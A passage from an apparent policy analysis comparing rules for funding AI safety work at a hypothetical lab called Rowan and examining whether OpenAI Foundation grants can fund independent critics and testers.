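The revenue rule gives the steadiest budget, so a laboratory could hire people in year A and still pay them in year B. But Rowan makes a loss in year A, so its investors in effect pay for the safety work, and they may press managers to drop the rule. People can also disagree about what counts as revenue. Investors who compared OpenAI with Anthropic had to decide whether to include sales made through cloud companies. If that decision changed Rowan's revenue by $20 billion, its safety budget would change by $400 million.

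The profit rule is the easiest for investors to accept because it costs nothing until Rowan makes a profit. For the same reason, it's the worst rule for safety before then. Managers can also avoid paying without breaking the rule. If Rowan spent another $6 billion on research in year B, it would report no profit and owe nothing.

The share rule pays the most over the two years, $3.12 billion, and provides money even when Rowan makes a loss. But the budget halves between year A and year B. The foundation could reduce the drop by calculating the 1% from an average of the last two years. If Rowan was also worth $800 billion the year before year A, the average in year B would be $600 billion, and the budget would be $1.56 billion instead of $1.04 billion. The foundation would still have to find buyers for its shares.

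None of the rules works well if revenue, profit and value all fall at once. Suppose that in a third year a competitor releases a better model. Rowan's revenue falls to $30 billion, it makes a large loss, and its value drops to $200 billion. The revenue rule then provides $600 million, the profit rule nothing and the share rule $520 million. This is also when Rowan's managers would be most tempted to release its next model early, so outside testing would be especially valuable.

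Who can change the rule matters just as much. If the revenue or profit rule is only company policy, Rowan's board can repeal it at one meeting. Repealing a rule in the company's charter would normally require a shareholder vote as well. The foundation's board could change the share rule unless it had made a binding promise to an attorney general. If Rowan's two boards had mostly the same members, as OpenAI's do, much the same people could repeal all three rules, so spreading the money across several rules would give little extra protection.

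A rule fixes the amount of money, while a ring-fence forbids the foundation to spend it on anything but safety. Without a ring-fence, Rowan's foundation could follow the share rule and still give the whole $2.08 billion to hospitals. A ring-fence would also protect money saved for bad years. If the foundation spent $1.56 billion on safety in year A and saved the other $520 million, it could spend $1.56 billion again in year B. Without a ring-fence, it would be tempted to spend those savings on its other programmes as soon as the share price fell and they all needed money.

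A ring-fence would have helped the Superalignment team too, if it had set an amount in chip hours for each quarter, let unused hours carry over, and allowed someone outside research management to check the figures. These terms would have made refusing the team's requests a visible breach of OpenAI's promise of computing power. Because OpenAI left them out, managers could treat each refusal as an ordinary budget decision.

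For a company like Rowan, the best combination is probably a revenue rule for its own safety staff and a share rule for the foundation's grants. Combined funding would still fall by 27%, from $3.08 billion in year A to $2.24 billion in year B, but the company would not have to shrink its own teams.

### Whether OpenAI's money can pay for its critics

Even if an AI company protects its safety budget from cuts, it can spend the whole budget on research that never makes the company look bad. Outside researchers who scrutinize the company need a funder who will renew their grants after they report unfavorable findings.

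So far, journalism offers more evidence on this than safety research does, because newsrooms take OpenAI's money and may also report on the company. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years. That total combines grants from the foundation's People-First AI Fund with money distributed through two journalism charities, and it doesn't show how much came from the company and how much from the foundation.

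Tofel once ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and both charities have been his consulting clients. He urges newsrooms to be realistic about OpenAI but doesn't think they should refuse corporate money in general. He argues that a newsroom that bans some donors raises doubts about whether it can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts.

This reasoning is less reassuring for a group that tests AI models. OpenAI is one of hundreds of subjects a newspaper covers, but a testing group may study the models of only three or four companies, so a grant from one of them, or from its foundation, affects a large part of the group's work.

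The OpenAI Foundation gives community groups good terms. It says the 163 grants it announced in October 2026 are unrestricted, and local journalism is one of the fund's three priorities. A local paper can use such a grant to pay a reporter who investigates data centres, and because the grant isn't tied to an approved project, the foundation has no project to cancel in response. But the paper's editor knows the foundation can decline to give a second grant.

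Critics of OpenAI who apply to the foundation may have to ask former OpenAI executives for money. Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, and the foundation also hired Anna Makanju to work with civil society groups. She had been OpenAI's vice president of global impact, according to Observer. They may judge applications fairly, but a group that has accused their former colleagues of recklessness could reasonably doubt that and decide not to apply.

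It is hard to find public examples of the foundation funding a group whose main work is to criticise OpenAI, rejecting a critic, or being turned down by a safety group that wants to stay independent. The lack of examples is weak evidence of anything, because rejected applicants seldom publicise their rejection, and Zaremba named no grantees when he described the first resilience grants.

Even when an outside funder pays an investigator, the company decides what the investigator may see. As Stan points out, Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in with money from Coefficient Giving, but OpenAI still had to invite it in and give it access.

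Grantees can partly protect themselves by limiting how much they take. Suppose a testing group has a budget of $10 million. If $6 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which then doesn't renew the grant after a damaging report, the group will have to lay off most of its staff. If only $1.5 million comes from the foundation, the group can publish the report and survive the loss. The foundation could make larger grants safe to accept by paying several years of funding upfront, with no right to take it back.
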